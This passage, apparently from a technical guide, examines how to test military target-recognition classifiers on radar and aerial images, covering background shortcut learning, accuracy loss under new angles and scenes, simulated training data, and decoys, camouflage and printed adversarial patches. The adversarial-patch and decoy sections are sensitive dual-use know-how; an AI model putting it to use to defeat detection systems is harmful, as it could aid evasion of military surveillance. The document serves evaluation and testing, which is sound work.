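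The backgrounds in ATRNet-STAR also help identify the vehicle, although its images come from five scenes, which was supposed to reduce this problem. The mask position accounts for very little of the 63.3 percent, and the network probably learned the parking places instead. Liu and colleagues say they did not move the vehicles often because of the time and cost. Under a random split, most test images also show the same patch of ground as a training image taken in another polarisation.

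The square is a crude mask, so neither control cleanly separates the vehicle from its surroundings. A typical vehicle in ATRNet-STAR fits in a box 45 pixels wide, while the square is 80 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the "target only" input is ground, shadow or anything else next to the vehicle. The 87.3 percent is therefore probably higher than the score would be with the vehicle alone.

The background-only input has the opposite problem, because it can contain part of the vehicle's shadow. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow 5.6 metres long, but the square extends only two or three metres beyond a typical vehicle. A shadow is legitimate evidence about the vehicle. By Shaya's account, Heiligers and Huizing reported in 2018 that shadows alone gave 77.0 percent accuracy on MSTAR. At 45 and 60 degrees a car's shadow fits inside the square, so shadows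 can explain only some of the 63.3 percent. A tester can get a cleaner answer by also blanking the shadow, whose length can be calculated from the vehicle's height and the depression angle.

### Whether the network uses the background

A high background-only score means that the ground contains information about the class. A network trained on full chips may not use that information, because it can also use the vehicle. Nor can the scores be read as shares of a total, since 73.3 and 98.5 add up to far more than 99.1. To find out what a trained network relies on, the tester has to change part of the image and see whether the label changes.

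According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in 2004 that several recognition methods scored well on the MSTAR dataset by exploiting identical clutter (radar echoes from the ground and vegetation) in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. In their 2020 survey of methods tested on MSTAR, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf still listed the identical clutter among the dataset's weaknesses.

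In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a trained classifier on images with parts removed. According to Shaya's summary, accuracy fell from 98 percent to 33 percent without the background clutter and to 27 percent without the vehicle, so removing the grass reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle. Some of the drop must have occurred because the altered images were unlike anything in the training set.

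Replacing the clutter with other real clutter avoids most of this problem. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) describes a test that replaces the ground around each MSTAR vehicle with ground from the programme's large scene images, which the same sensor recorded. Two other tests keep the original ground but make it about 1.4 times brighter or dimmer relative to the vehicle. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which swapped clutter cut accuracy to between 50 and 60 percent. A swap test is the most practical check when the vendor will not share the training data, because a buyer can run it on finished software without retraining.

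Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated how much each image region contributes to a network's score. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the score for the correct type is 0 with neither clutter nor target, 4 with the clutter alone, 6 with the target alone and 12 with both. Adding the clutter first raises the score by 4, while adding it after the target raises the score by 6, from 6 to 12. The clutter's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 5. The same calculation gives the target 7, and the two values add up to the full 12.

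Li and colleagues did this with three regions (clutter, target and shadow), which can be ordered in six ways, and removed a region by overwriting it with faint noise. They tested eight networks on MSTAR. The clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent and exceeded the target's in four of the networks. A buyer who chose by test accuracy alone would have picked the network that relied most on clutter. Its accuracy was 98.2 percent, and the clutter's share was 50 percent, compared with 27 percent for the target.

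They found that part of the cause is that each vehicle type in MSTAR has its own typical ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness, which is nearly the same in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter to even out the ratios, the clutter's share fell. The larger networks still used the clutter's texture, which rescaling does not change. All the public vehicle images show flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation can alter the echoes from one patch to the next.

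*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), by contrast, concluded that its MSTAR network relied only on information from the target. It used three methods for finding the parts of an image that influence a network. Heiligers and Huizing had also used Grad-CAM, one of those methods, but found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten types. Both results could be right, because networks trained on the same images can rely on different cues, as the wide range in Li and colleagues' figures suggests. Finding that one network relies only on the target is therefore weak evidence that another does, and testers have to repeat the check for each new version of the software.

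### What the background does on new ground

In the results so far, the background has only raised scores, but it becomes harmful when the vehicles appear in surroundings different from those in training. The last column of the table gives results for networks trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested in a city, a factory and woodland.

The background-only network was right on 75.6 percent of held-back images from the training scenes. Its accuracy fell to 6.9 percent in the new scenes, barely above the 5.2 percent achievable from the mask position, so what it had learned about the ground was specific to the training scenes.

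The network given full chips scored 22.8 percent, while the one given only the target scored 30.8 percent. Both had the same information about the vehicle, so they should have scored about the same if the first had ignored the background. It had instead learned to treat certain textures as evidence for certain vehicles, and in the new scenes those textures led it to the wrong ones. For example, a patch of rubble beside a factory might resemble the stony ground where one lorry had stood, making the network more likely to choose that lorry. Hiding the surroundings raised the score in all three new scenes, by 8.6 points at the factory, 8.0 in the city and 3.9 in woodland.

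Most of the failure, however, came from inside the square. Full-chip accuracy fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones, and hiding the surroundings recovered only eight of them. The target-only network's accuracy also fell, from 94.7 percent to 30.8. The square still contains some misleading ground, and the vehicles themselves look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues describe buildings and roadside trees whose shadows cover vehicles at the factory, and woodland trees whose echoes overlap the vehicles'. Training on vehicles cut out from their backgrounds would be worth trying, but these results give no reason to expect it to solve the problem.

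Pretraining on a large amount of radar imagery did not stop a network from relying on the vehicle's surroundings. ConvNeXt-Small had started from ordinary photographs, so Shaya repeated the controls with SARATR-X, which had learned from about 180,000 SAR images before its training on vehicle types. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR's random split, which is 5.9 and 4.2 points more than ConvNeXt-Small. The two networks scored almost the same on full chips, so an ordinary test would not have revealed this difference. In the new scenes, SARATR-X also scored higher on the target alone (26.1 percent) than on the full chip (16.8 percent).

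Shaya suggests that SARATR-X may rely more on the background because it learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images, which may have made it good at modelling the texture of terrain, but he has not tested this. He tried only one such model with one training recipe, did not tune the settings of either network, and had to enlarge the chips from 128 to 224 pixels to suit SARATR-X. The extra reliance on the background appeared in every run on both datasets, so he does not expect a different recipe to reverse it, though it might narrow the gap. Two networks are too few to show whether pretraining on radar images generally has this effect.

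### When the surroundings are fair evidence

A developer might reply that analysts use the surroundings too. They look for tracks across a field, vehicles parked in a military pattern, or a nearby road that could bear the weight of a tank. A recogniser that ignored these clues would discard information.

Medicine has a similar dispute. Journalists reported that a skin cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Branwen asks whether this is a fault. If dermatologists keep measuring worrying lesions, the ruler remains informative, and a classifier that uses it may be more accurate in the clinic. It would do badly at a new clinic that measured every lesion.

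The reply holds when the surroundings are connected to the target for a reason that will still apply where the software is used. Tanks, for example, are heavy and run on metal treads, so they leave tracks in any soft ground. A BTR-70 has no such connection to the patch of Alabama grass where somebody happened to park it for a data collection. The 16-pixel-wide frame of ground in the MSTAR experiment contains very little of what an analyst would call context.

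Even a real link between vehicles and their surroundings can hold only in some places. One of Branwen's correspondents remembered a lecturer from Czechoslovakia who expected to see tanks on a motorway, whereas most British people did not. Context also helps more with some questions than with others. A row of revetments (earth banks that protect parked vehicles) suggests that a shape is military, but it is little help in telling whether the shape is a T-72 or a T-62.

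Running the background-only control on sites the network has never seen can help settle whether the surroundings are good evidence. If they are, the score should stay well above chance. In Shaya's experiment it fell from 75.6 percent to 6.9 percent, so those backgrounds fail this test. The new sites have to resemble the places where the software will be used, including in how often targets appear in each kind of surroundings.

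A classifier that passes can still mislead an analyst who does not know what evidence the label is based on. In an invented example, one candidate in 20 is a tank, so the odds are 1 to 19. This candidate's echoes are nine times as likely if it is a tank as if it is not, and its surroundings are four times as likely. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, a classifier that uses both raises the odds to 36 to 19, or a probability of 65 percent. An analyst who sees the label, finds the surroundings convincing and multiplies by four again counts the surroundings twice and gets 144 to 19, or 88 percent.

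Such a classifier will also tend to miss a tank in a farmyard and to classify a civilian lorry parked in a barracks as a tank. An analyst who judges by the same surroundings will tend to agree with it in both cases. A developer who wants to use context could instead supply two scores, one from the vehicle and its shadow and one from the surroundings, so that the analyst can see when they conflict.

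## Measuring how much accuracy is lost when conditions change

A classifier that doesn't use the ground around a vehicle can still fail when the vehicle itself looks different, and hiding the surroundings recovered little of the accuracy that Shaya's networks lost in new scenes. To find out which changes reduce accuracy, a tester changes one condition and keeps the others as they were in training. For example, the tester trains a network on X-band images, then tests it on Ku-band images of the same vehicles, in the same places and from the same angles. The loss is the difference between the network's score on the Ku-band images and its score on images it hasn't seen that were taken under the training conditions.

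Testing one condition at a time does not show how changes combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier scores 95 percent when it has both a vehicle's bright points and its shadow, and 90 percent with either one alone. A new angle that spoils the bright points lowers the score by five points, and so does a hillside that hides the shadow. If both happen at once, the classifier has neither cue and may do no better than chance. After testing single changes, the tester should therefore test the few combinations most likely to occur in use.

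### Five changes on ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues tested ten recognition methods on ATRNet-STAR, changing five conditions in turn. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for SARATR-X, the network pre-trained on radar images, and for the best of the ten methods in each test. Random guessing would label 2.5 percent correctly.

| Condition changed | Training images | Test images | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
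|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random 70 percent | Remaining 30 percent | 96.4 | 96.4 (SARATR-X) |
| Band | X | Ku | 89.2 | 89.2 (SARATR-X) |
| Polarisation | One | The other three | 84.6 | 84.6 (SARATR-X) |
| Depression angle | 15 degrees | 30, 45 and 60 degrees | 39.9 | 43.1 (ConvNeXt) |
| Azimuth | 0 to 60 degrees | 60 to 360 degrees | 26.4 | 29.0 (ViT) |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 19.5 | 33.6 (HDANet) |

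Even the smallest loss, a drop in accuracy from 96.4 to 89.2 percent, matters to an analyst because it triples the share of wrong labels, from 3.6 to 10.8 percent.

The networks in the lower five rows had only 18,600 to 27,700 training images, against 68,091 in the first row. The smaller training sets explain little of the steep drop in accuracy, because the band and polarisation tests had similarly small ones and still produced scores above 80 percent. Those two scores probably overstate how well the networks would do with a new radar over new terrain. The image counts suggest that nearly every test image has a close match in the training set, showing the same vehicle in the same parking place from the same side, so the network can use the ground as well as the vehicle to make its identification.

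The sizes of the changes are not comparable either. The azimuth test withholds five-sixths of the viewing angles around the vehicle, a gap that a developer can usually avoid by flying all the way round it. The scene test moves from open ground to cluttered ground, so its results reflect both how unfamiliar the new scenes are and how difficult they are. In woodland, SARATR-X scored 2.7 percent, no better than guessing.

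No method came first in all five tests, and a buyer who chose by the standard test would have missed the best network for new scenes, HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle. It came fifth of ten under standard conditions with 89.1 percent, but its 27.6 percent in woodland was ten times SARATR-X's score. Two methods that use the phase of the radar echo as well as its strength also did fairly well in new scenes, but they did worse than most when the band or polarisation changed.

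The losses are similar when the software has to find the vehicle as well as name it. On a combined measure of both, the best detector in new scenes scored 37.2, down from 90.9 under standard conditions.

### Why angle and scene cost more than band

When the band changes, the same plates and corners face the radar at the same distances, so the bright points and the shadow stay in the same places in the image. Some points become stronger or weaker, and echoes within a cell interfere differently because the wavelength is shorter. A change of polarisation also mostly alters the strength of the points. A network that has learned how the points are arranged can therefore still make some use of that arrangement.

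Changing the depression angle moves the points in the radar image. For a vehicle of height $h$ seen at depression angle $\delta$, the shadow is $h/\tan\delta$ long, and the roof shifts towards the sensor by $h\tan\delta$, an effect called layover. If the vehicle is 2.4 metres high, raising the angle from 15 to 60 degrees shortens the shadow from 9 to 1.4 metres and increases the roof's shift from 0.6 to 4.2 metres. The surfaces that face the radar squarely also change with the angle.

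A change of azimuth can replace almost all the points, since a radar in front of a lorry receives few echoes from its tailgate. The results for separate sectors fit this explanation. SARATR-X scored 46.7 percent between 300 and 360 degrees but 28.9 percent between 60 and 120, although both sectors border the one it trained on, 0 to 60 degrees. It probably did better in the first sector because most vehicles are roughly symmetrical, so the view from 330 degrees is close to a mirror image of the view from 30.

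Shadows from buildings and echoes from trees interfere with a vehicle's radar echoes. Even in the open, some of the pulse bounces off the ground before reaching the vehicle, so rough or wet ground changes the vehicle's signature.

### The gap to the nearest training angle

The official depression test uses only one training angle, so it cannot show whether training on a broader set of angles would help. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small separately on each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three of the four depression angles, and tested each network at the angles left out. Every network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among its training angles, so using more angles did not increase the amount of data. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

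| Gap to nearest training angle | One training angle | Two | Three | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57.9 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 57 |
| 30 degrees | 39.3 | 36.8 | – | 39 |
| 45 degrees | 26.0 | – | – | 26 |

Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent when tested at that angle. The gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle explains most of the loss at other angles, and for a given gap, training at more angles doesn't improve accuracy. Training on both sides of the test angle hardly helps. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent at 45 degrees, and one trained at 30 and 60 scored 71.3. Adding a distant angle can even lower accuracy, because fewer of the training images then come from the near angle. A network trained at 15 and 30 degrees scored only 63.9 percent at 45.

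Training on more than one angle helps if the aircraft will fly at all four, because the extra angles close gaps in coverage. Averaging Shaya's scores over the four angles, with his validation scores used for the angles in training, gives 62.5 percent for the best single angle (45 degrees), 69.8 percent for the best pair (30 and 60) and 71.6 percent for the best set of three.

Individual results also vary widely around the averages in the table, from 37 to 73 percent at a gap of 15 degrees. Networks transfer best between 30 and 45 degrees, at 71 to 72 percent in either direction, and worst to 60 degrees. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflectors all change fastest at steep angles, though he has not tested this. According to the formulas above, layover does change fastest at steep angles, but shadows change fastest at shallow ones. Together, these two effects would explain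 why networks transfer best between the middle angles.

Collecting more images at one angle is a poor substitute for collecting them at the angle where the system will be used. Liu and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt on every image taken at 15 degrees, nearly three times as many as Shaya used for the same test. Their network scored 63.2 percent at 30 degrees, compared with 54.6 for Shaya's, and 45.1 percent at 45 degrees, compared with 41.0. At 60 degrees it scored 21.3 percent, compared with 22.4, so the extra images did not help there. The comparison is rough because the training recipes also differed.

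### When only some types are missing

Real target libraries have uneven gaps because an armed force can image its own vehicles from any angle but may have only a few views of an opponent's. Shaya simulated this by training on images of 30 vehicle types at two depression angles and of ten other types at only one. He then tested all 40 types at the second angle, and repeated the experiment with different groups of ten until every type had lacked that angle in training once. Each type had 230 training images.

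| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Missing types, when the other 30 have them | The other 30 types | Missing types labelled as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 → 45 degrees | 71.0 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 26.4 |
| 15 → 45 degrees | 41.0 | 28.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| 15 → 60 degrees | 22.4 | 9.0 | 68.6 | 89.5 |

At a gap of 45 degrees, completing the library for 30 of the 40 types cut accuracy on the other ten from 22.4 to 9.0 percent. Every training image at 60 degrees showed one of the 30 types, so the network came to associate the short shadow and displaced roof of a steep image with those types and not the others. It assigned 89.5 percent of the other ten types' images to the 30, compared with about 75 percent expected from random guessing.

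When the developer adds the new images, average accuracy at 60 degrees over all 40 types rises from 22.4 to 53.7 percent, but the software becomes worse at recognising the ten missing types and more likely to call them something else. The average hides this decline, which is a problem if the missing types are enemy vehicles.

Shaya proposes a check that works with the existing network. The collection angle of an image is always known, so the software can compute how far that angle is from the nearest library image of each candidate type, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. It has to do this for every type that might be present. If it checks only the type the network named, it will nearly always find good coverage, because the network tends to name types that have library images near that angle.

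### Aircraft at a new airport, angle or season

Liu and colleagues consider aircraft harder to classify in radar images than vehicles or ships, because their streamlined surfaces give less distinctive echoes. Aircraft also tend to park in the same spots, facing the same way, for long periods, so a model can easily learn to recognize the parking place instead of the aircraft.

Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, measured how a change of conditions affects such networks. The team, mostly from the German Aerospace Center, used 60 images of five airports, taken between 2015 and 2019 by the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. Experienced operators marked 2,334 aircraft and checked the labels against simulated signatures. The four most common types, which the study calls A to D, accounted for 1,614 of the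 aircraft. The networks had to recognize these four types and reject eight rarer ones, along with many patches of background, most of which were chosen because they contained man-made objects with strong echoes.

The clearest results are for distinguishing type D from everything else. The table gives recall, in percent, for a small network built for the study and for InceptionV3, a standard image classifier.

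| Test | Small network | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| One airport, random split | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Same airport, new viewing angle | 44.6 | 66.2 |
| Same airport, winter | 51.0 | 52.9 |
| Five airports, random split | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Airport not in training | 71.6 | 85.3 |

The viewing angle is the incidence angle, measured from the vertical. The test images were taken at about 43 degrees and the training images at about 16, 31 and 52, so the nearest training angle was only nine degrees away. The angles in ATRNet-STAR are at least 15 degrees apart, so tests on it could not show a loss from a nine-degree change. But the networks had only three training images at 52 degrees, and more might have improved their accuracy.

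In winter the networks missed about half the type D aircraft. Snow had drifted around the parked aircraft and returned echoes about as bright as their tails and fuselages. InceptionV3's overall accuracy was still 95.7 percent because background patches and other aircraft types greatly outnumbered type D. In five of the six results under changed conditions, at least 96 percent of the patches labelled type D were correct, so an analyst who checked only those patches would find very few errors and would not see the missed aircraft.

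Pulella and colleagues found a severe loss of accuracy when the viewing geometry changed, and they conclude that geometry matters more than the shape of the aircraft. Their figures do not establish that geometry matters more than season, because each test contained only a few dozen aircraft and the difference could be chance. The results for all four types are even less reliable. The new-airport test contained one aircraft of type A and none of type B. InceptionV3's average over the types was higher at the new viewing angle (95 percent) than on the random split (82 percent), because a single aircraft of a rare type can move that average by many points.

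Their practical advice is to narrow the task by fixing the aircraft types, the airports and the viewing geometry. This is fairly realistic for airfields, because a satellite repeats its orbit and an operator can request passes that match the training images. But a drone crew looking for vehicles near a front line may have to fly wherever air defences allow.

### Changes that people hardly notice

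An image can cause recognition software to fail and still be easy for a person to interpret, so an analyst may not notice when the software is likely to fail. Gerg and Monga (2022) showed this in *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, using synthetic aperture sonar, which builds images of the seabed from sound much as SAR builds images from radar. They altered images in ways that occur in practice, added a common focusing error, and placed real targets on real seabeds in combinations absent from the networks' training data. The changes easily fooled the networks, yet the images were "trivial for human operators to interpret".

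Many of the networks relied almost entirely on coarse patterns of light and dark. Performance also varied widely with a network's design and training, so an analyst who has learned one system's weak points cannot assume that its replacement shares them. Analysts may not read radar images of vehicles as easily as the operators read these sonar images. Even so, they cannot take an image's ordinary appearance as evidence that it is ordinary for the classifier.

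Accuracy losses measured on radar images do not carry over to photographs. Photographs change more smoothly with viewing angle, so a 15-degree difference in angle should reduce an optical classifier's accuracy less than a radar classifier's. Sunlight, haze and seasonal changes in colour affect photographs but not radar images, so testers have to measure those losses separately.

### What the remedies gain

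**Large pre-trained models.** The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes HiViT, which has the same architecture as SARATR-X but lacks its pre-training on radar images. Comparing the two shows what that pre-training adds.

| Condition changed | HiViT | SARATR-X | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 96.4 | 9.6 |
| Band | 70.7 | 89.2 | 18.5 |
| Polarisation | 67.1 | 84.6 | 17.5 |
| Depression angle | 31.4 | 39.9 | 8.5 |
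| Azimuth | 22.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 |
| Scene | 15.8 | 19.5 | 3.7 |

Pre-training helps most with the changes that reduced accuracy the least without it, such as a new radar, and does very little for a new landscape.

A newer model scores much higher. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.4 percent on ATRNet-STAR after training only a simple classifier on top of the frozen network. The roughly 320,000 images used in pre-training included 68,091 from ATRNet-STAR, exactly the number in its standard training set. Pre-training did not use the labels, but it did include images of these vehicles in these places. The score is therefore good evidence of performance in familiar conditions but weak evidence of performance in new ones. Models that link images to text have not solved this problem so far. Shaya tested frozen features from CLIP, which was trained on captioned photographs,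 and from SARCLIP, a radar counterpart. Both scored well below fully trained networks on MSTAR.

A developer can also train the network to rely less on whatever will change. HDANet's accuracy in new scenes is 33.6 percent, about twice ConvNeXt's 16.5 percent, but its accuracy under standard conditions is seven points lower. Shaya raised accuracy in new scenes by eight points just by hiding the surroundings. With either method, about two in three labels in new scenes are still wrong.

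**Simulated training images.** In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) trained networks entirely on simulated images and tested them on measured MSTAR images of ten vehicle types. The team works for the French company that develops the simulator, so it had an interest in a good result. But the test was reasonably hard, because the team used vehicle models downloaded from the internet, many of which had the wrong turret position, dimensions or fittings. The accuracy below, in percent, rose as the team added techniques one at a time.

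| Training method | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 23.5 |
| Random shifts of the vehicle within the image | 43.1 |
| Random changes to background, noise, resolution and bright points | 50.5 |
| Adversarial training | 66.7 |
| A larger network | 73.4 |
| Averaging over ten networks and 20 shifted copies of each image | 75.3 |

The random changes are a form of domain randomisation, which varies the simulated images so widely that real ones may fall within their range. Adversarial training alters the pixels of each training image in the direction that most increases the network's error, so that the network learns not to depend on small details. The final accuracy of 75.3 percent is well below the usual 99 percent on MSTAR, but the network had not been trained on images of the grass on which each vehicle stood, so it could not have identified vehicles by the ground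 beneath them. Accuracy for individual vehicle types ranged from 48 percent for the BRDM-2, a scout car, to 96 percent for the 2S1, a self-propelled howitzer.

Higher scores from simulation need checking, because they may depend on what the simulation's makers knew about the test vehicles. Camus and colleagues report that Inkawhich and colleagues reached 91 percent accuracy with simulated images from SAMPLE. SAMPLE's makers had used notes and photographs of the same vehicles that appear in the measured images. Nobody will have such notes about an enemy's tank. The makers had also shifted the measured images to line up with the simulated ones. When Camus and colleagues removed this alignment and added other T-72s and BMP-2s to the test, none of the same methods scored above 49 percent, or above 66 percent with random shifts in training. With less faithful simulations, the method that had scored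 91 percent scored 20 percent.

Training on measured images can fail in a similar way. When Camus and colleagues trained a network on one T-72 and tested it on others, accuracy fell from 93.4 to 71.6 percent. For the BMP-2, it fell from 80.5 to 67.7 percent. Their simulation-trained networks did better on both types, at 77.2 and 80.2 percent, but the comparison favours simulation because it compares ten large networks working together with a single network of an older, smaller design.

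Another approach is to train a second network to make simulated images look like measured ones. Camus and colleagues cite results of almost 95 percent for this, but it needs measured images to learn from, and in their earlier work it failed on types that had none.

**Local data.** The largest gains come from collecting images under the new conditions. In Shaya's library experiment, the 30 covered types had 115 images each at the test angle, with no more images in total than before. Compared with having none at that angle, their accuracy rose by 15 points at a gap of 15 degrees, 40 points at 30 degrees and 46 points at 45 degrees. The random split inflates these gains somewhat because it leaves near-copies of test images in the training set. Even so, no other remedy improves accuracy nearly as much at the large angle gaps.

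The first local images improve accuracy the most. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images, so going from 10 images per type to 20 gains about as much as going from 100 to 200. A crew with one day of flying should therefore photograph many types a few times each. This also keeps the field images from becoming another partial library, since the easiest vehicles to photograph there are friendly or civilian. If a developer retrains on those alone, the system becomes more likely to mislabel an enemy vehicle seen under the new conditions as one of them.

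## Testing against decoys, camouflage and other deliberate changes

An opponent who hides a tank or builds a fake one is trying to make the classifier fail, and can repeat whatever works. The seasons, angles and terrain in the tests so far were not chosen for that purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester tries five ways of covering a tank. The classifier misses 5 percent of the tanks under four of the covers and 60 percent under the fifth, or 16 percent on average. The opponent can do better than that average without access to the software. If tanks under the fifth cover keep surviving air attacks, other crews will copy it, and the miss rate will climb towards 60 percent. The developer can then retrain the classifier on images of that cover, but the opponent will look for another that works.

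Camouflage makes the software miss real targets, while decoys make it flag false ones. In the invented scene with 1,000 chips, the software flagged 40 of 50 tanks and 38 other objects. If the opponent adds 50 decoys and the software flags them as readily as real tanks, it makes 40 more false flags and precision falls from 51 to 34 percent. Recall stays at 80 percent, so a test that reports only recall will not show the drop in precision.

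### Kosovo, Ukraine and the tyres on Russian bombers

NATO repeatedly lowered its count of the tanks it had hit during its eleven-week bombing of Yugoslav forces in Kosovo in 1999. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported in July that officials had first claimed 150 and then 110, and that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were wooden decoys draped with plastic sheeting. In September NATO published an assessment of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which Castle (1999) breaks down in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*.

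| What investigators concluded | Strike reports |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found at the site | 26 |
| Hit confirmed by other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

At least nine of the reports, about 5 percent, were of hits on decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed reports had also been of decoys, the share would be 38 percent. Some of the 67 confirmed hits may have been on decoys too. A pilot's report needed only one other source to count as confirmed, and 55 percent of all confirmed strikes had only one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), which defends the Air Force's figures. RAND's *Disjointed War* lists cockpit video and images from before and after the strike among the accepted sources, but a wooden tank that deceived a pilot might well look like a tank in the video too.

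Newsweek's famous claim that NATO destroyed only 14 tanks leaves out 12 self-propelled guns that NATO included in its 26 wrecks, so the dispute is over the 67 hits without a wreck. NATO argued that the Serbs had removed the damaged vehicles, and Castle mentions tracks where they had dragged tanks away. *Disjointed War* reports that a team inspecting the sites found no drag marks. But the inspectors reached some sites three months after the strike, so the lack of wrecks and drag marks doesn't show whether the 67 hits were real.

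In at least nine cases, decoys deceived the aircrew and controllers who chose the targets. None of the accounts involves recognition software. The figures are also of little use for judging camouflage, because strike reports don't include tanks that nobody saw under the trees.

Both armies in Ukraine have used wooden and inflatable decoys since 2022. A video of a missile hitting a decoy shows that the attacker chose a false target, but rarely whether a person or a program made the mistake.

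The example most often linked to machine recognition is Russia's use of car tyres to cover bombers at Engels air base, which satellite photographs showed in August 2023. A year later, The Defense Post reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had said many computer vision models would "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took her remarks as confirmation that this was the tyres' purpose. Its earlier article, *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, had suggested that tyres might break up the aircraft's heat signature. Business Insider was more cautious, reporting only that tyres can confuse missiles that use image matching and that some observers had thought the tyres were shields.

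None of these reports describes a missile that missed because of the tyres, or a test with and without them. People could still see that the aircraft were bombers. A well-placed official judged that the tyres deceive machines, which is reasonable, but a tester can check this directly by photographing the same parked aircraft from the same angle with and without tyres.

### Printing a pattern and filming it from above

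An opponent with a copy of the detector can go further and compute a coloured pattern, called an adversarial patch, that lowers the detector's score. Most experiments only paste the patch into existing images, but Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed theirs. They placed the patches on the roofs of three cars, or on the ground around them, and filmed from a tenth floor 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. Their detector was YOLOv3, a widely used network that they had trained further on overhead photographs of cars.

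The table shows how far the detector's average objectness score fell when the pattern was present. This score is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object.

| Position of the pattern | Scene | Fall in average score |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | Street, from 40 m | 66 to 80 percent |
| Around the car | Street, from 40 m | 25 to 57 percent |
| On the roof | Car park, from 60 m | 25 to 79 percent |

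A car can score lower and still be detected. With a threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 still gets a box after its score falls 25 percent, to 0.67, but not after it falls 79 percent, to 0.19.

Du and colleagues knew everything about the detector, and they computed each pattern from images of the place where they later tested it. They printed no random patterns for comparison, but in their digital tests a random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 29 percent in the street and 51 percent in the car park. Two of the three printed patterns in the car park lowered it no further than that. Some of the measured effect may therefore have come simply from covering the roof.

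*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) does not add a second outdoor experiment, since its table of outdoor results repeats the 2021 figures and cites them. Its new results are digital, and they do include the random patterns. The table gives mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 100.

| Added to the image | Ordinary images | With simulated weather |
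|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.2 | 34.2 |
| Random pattern on the roof | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| Computed pattern on the roof | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Random pattern around the car | 27.3 | 18.0 |
| Computed pattern around the car | 7.5 | 9.5 |

On ordinary images, the computed roof pattern lowered the detector's score by 50 points and the random one lowered it by 36. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computation, but on this measure a random pattern produced more than half the loss in both positions. Simulated weather alone lowered the score by 22 points, so a tester who compared a bare car in sunshine with a patterned car in fog would attribute much of the fog's effect to the pattern.

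Digital tests can also rank threats in the wrong order. When pasted into images, patterns on the ground around the car lowered the objectness score the most, but when printed they were less effective than roof patterns. Woo and Lee suggest that changes of view and small placement errors disturb a pattern on the ground, while a roof pattern moves with the car.

### Whether computed patterns survive outdoors

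Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The team, mostly from RAND, fixed printed patterns about 1.2 metres square to a Jeep or laid them along its route through the Californian desert. A drone filmed 22 videos, mostly from about 120 metres up. The team found no frame in which a pattern worked, and concluded that the danger from such attacks may be overstated.

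Close-up phone photographs of the printed patterns still produced false detections, so printing alone did not stop the patterns from working. Pasting a pattern digitally into a desert image also worked. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the patterns failed outdoors because of the change of scale. In one digital example, shrinking either the pattern or the background to 89.5 percent of its size removed the effect completely. The mismatch was far larger outdoors. A pattern computed for satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels would have had to be 48 metres wide on the ground, roughly 40 times its printed width.

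The test was hard for both the attacker and the detectors. None of the four networks had trained on footage from the test site, although one had trained on drone photographs of a military vehicle in the Californian desert. Another scored only 5 out of 100 on its own test images before any attack. The team judged the outdoor results by looking at frames, tried one method of attack, and mostly left out the step meant to keep patterns effective when the view changes. They acknowledge these limits and doubt that a bigger budget would have changed the outcome, though they call this conjecture.

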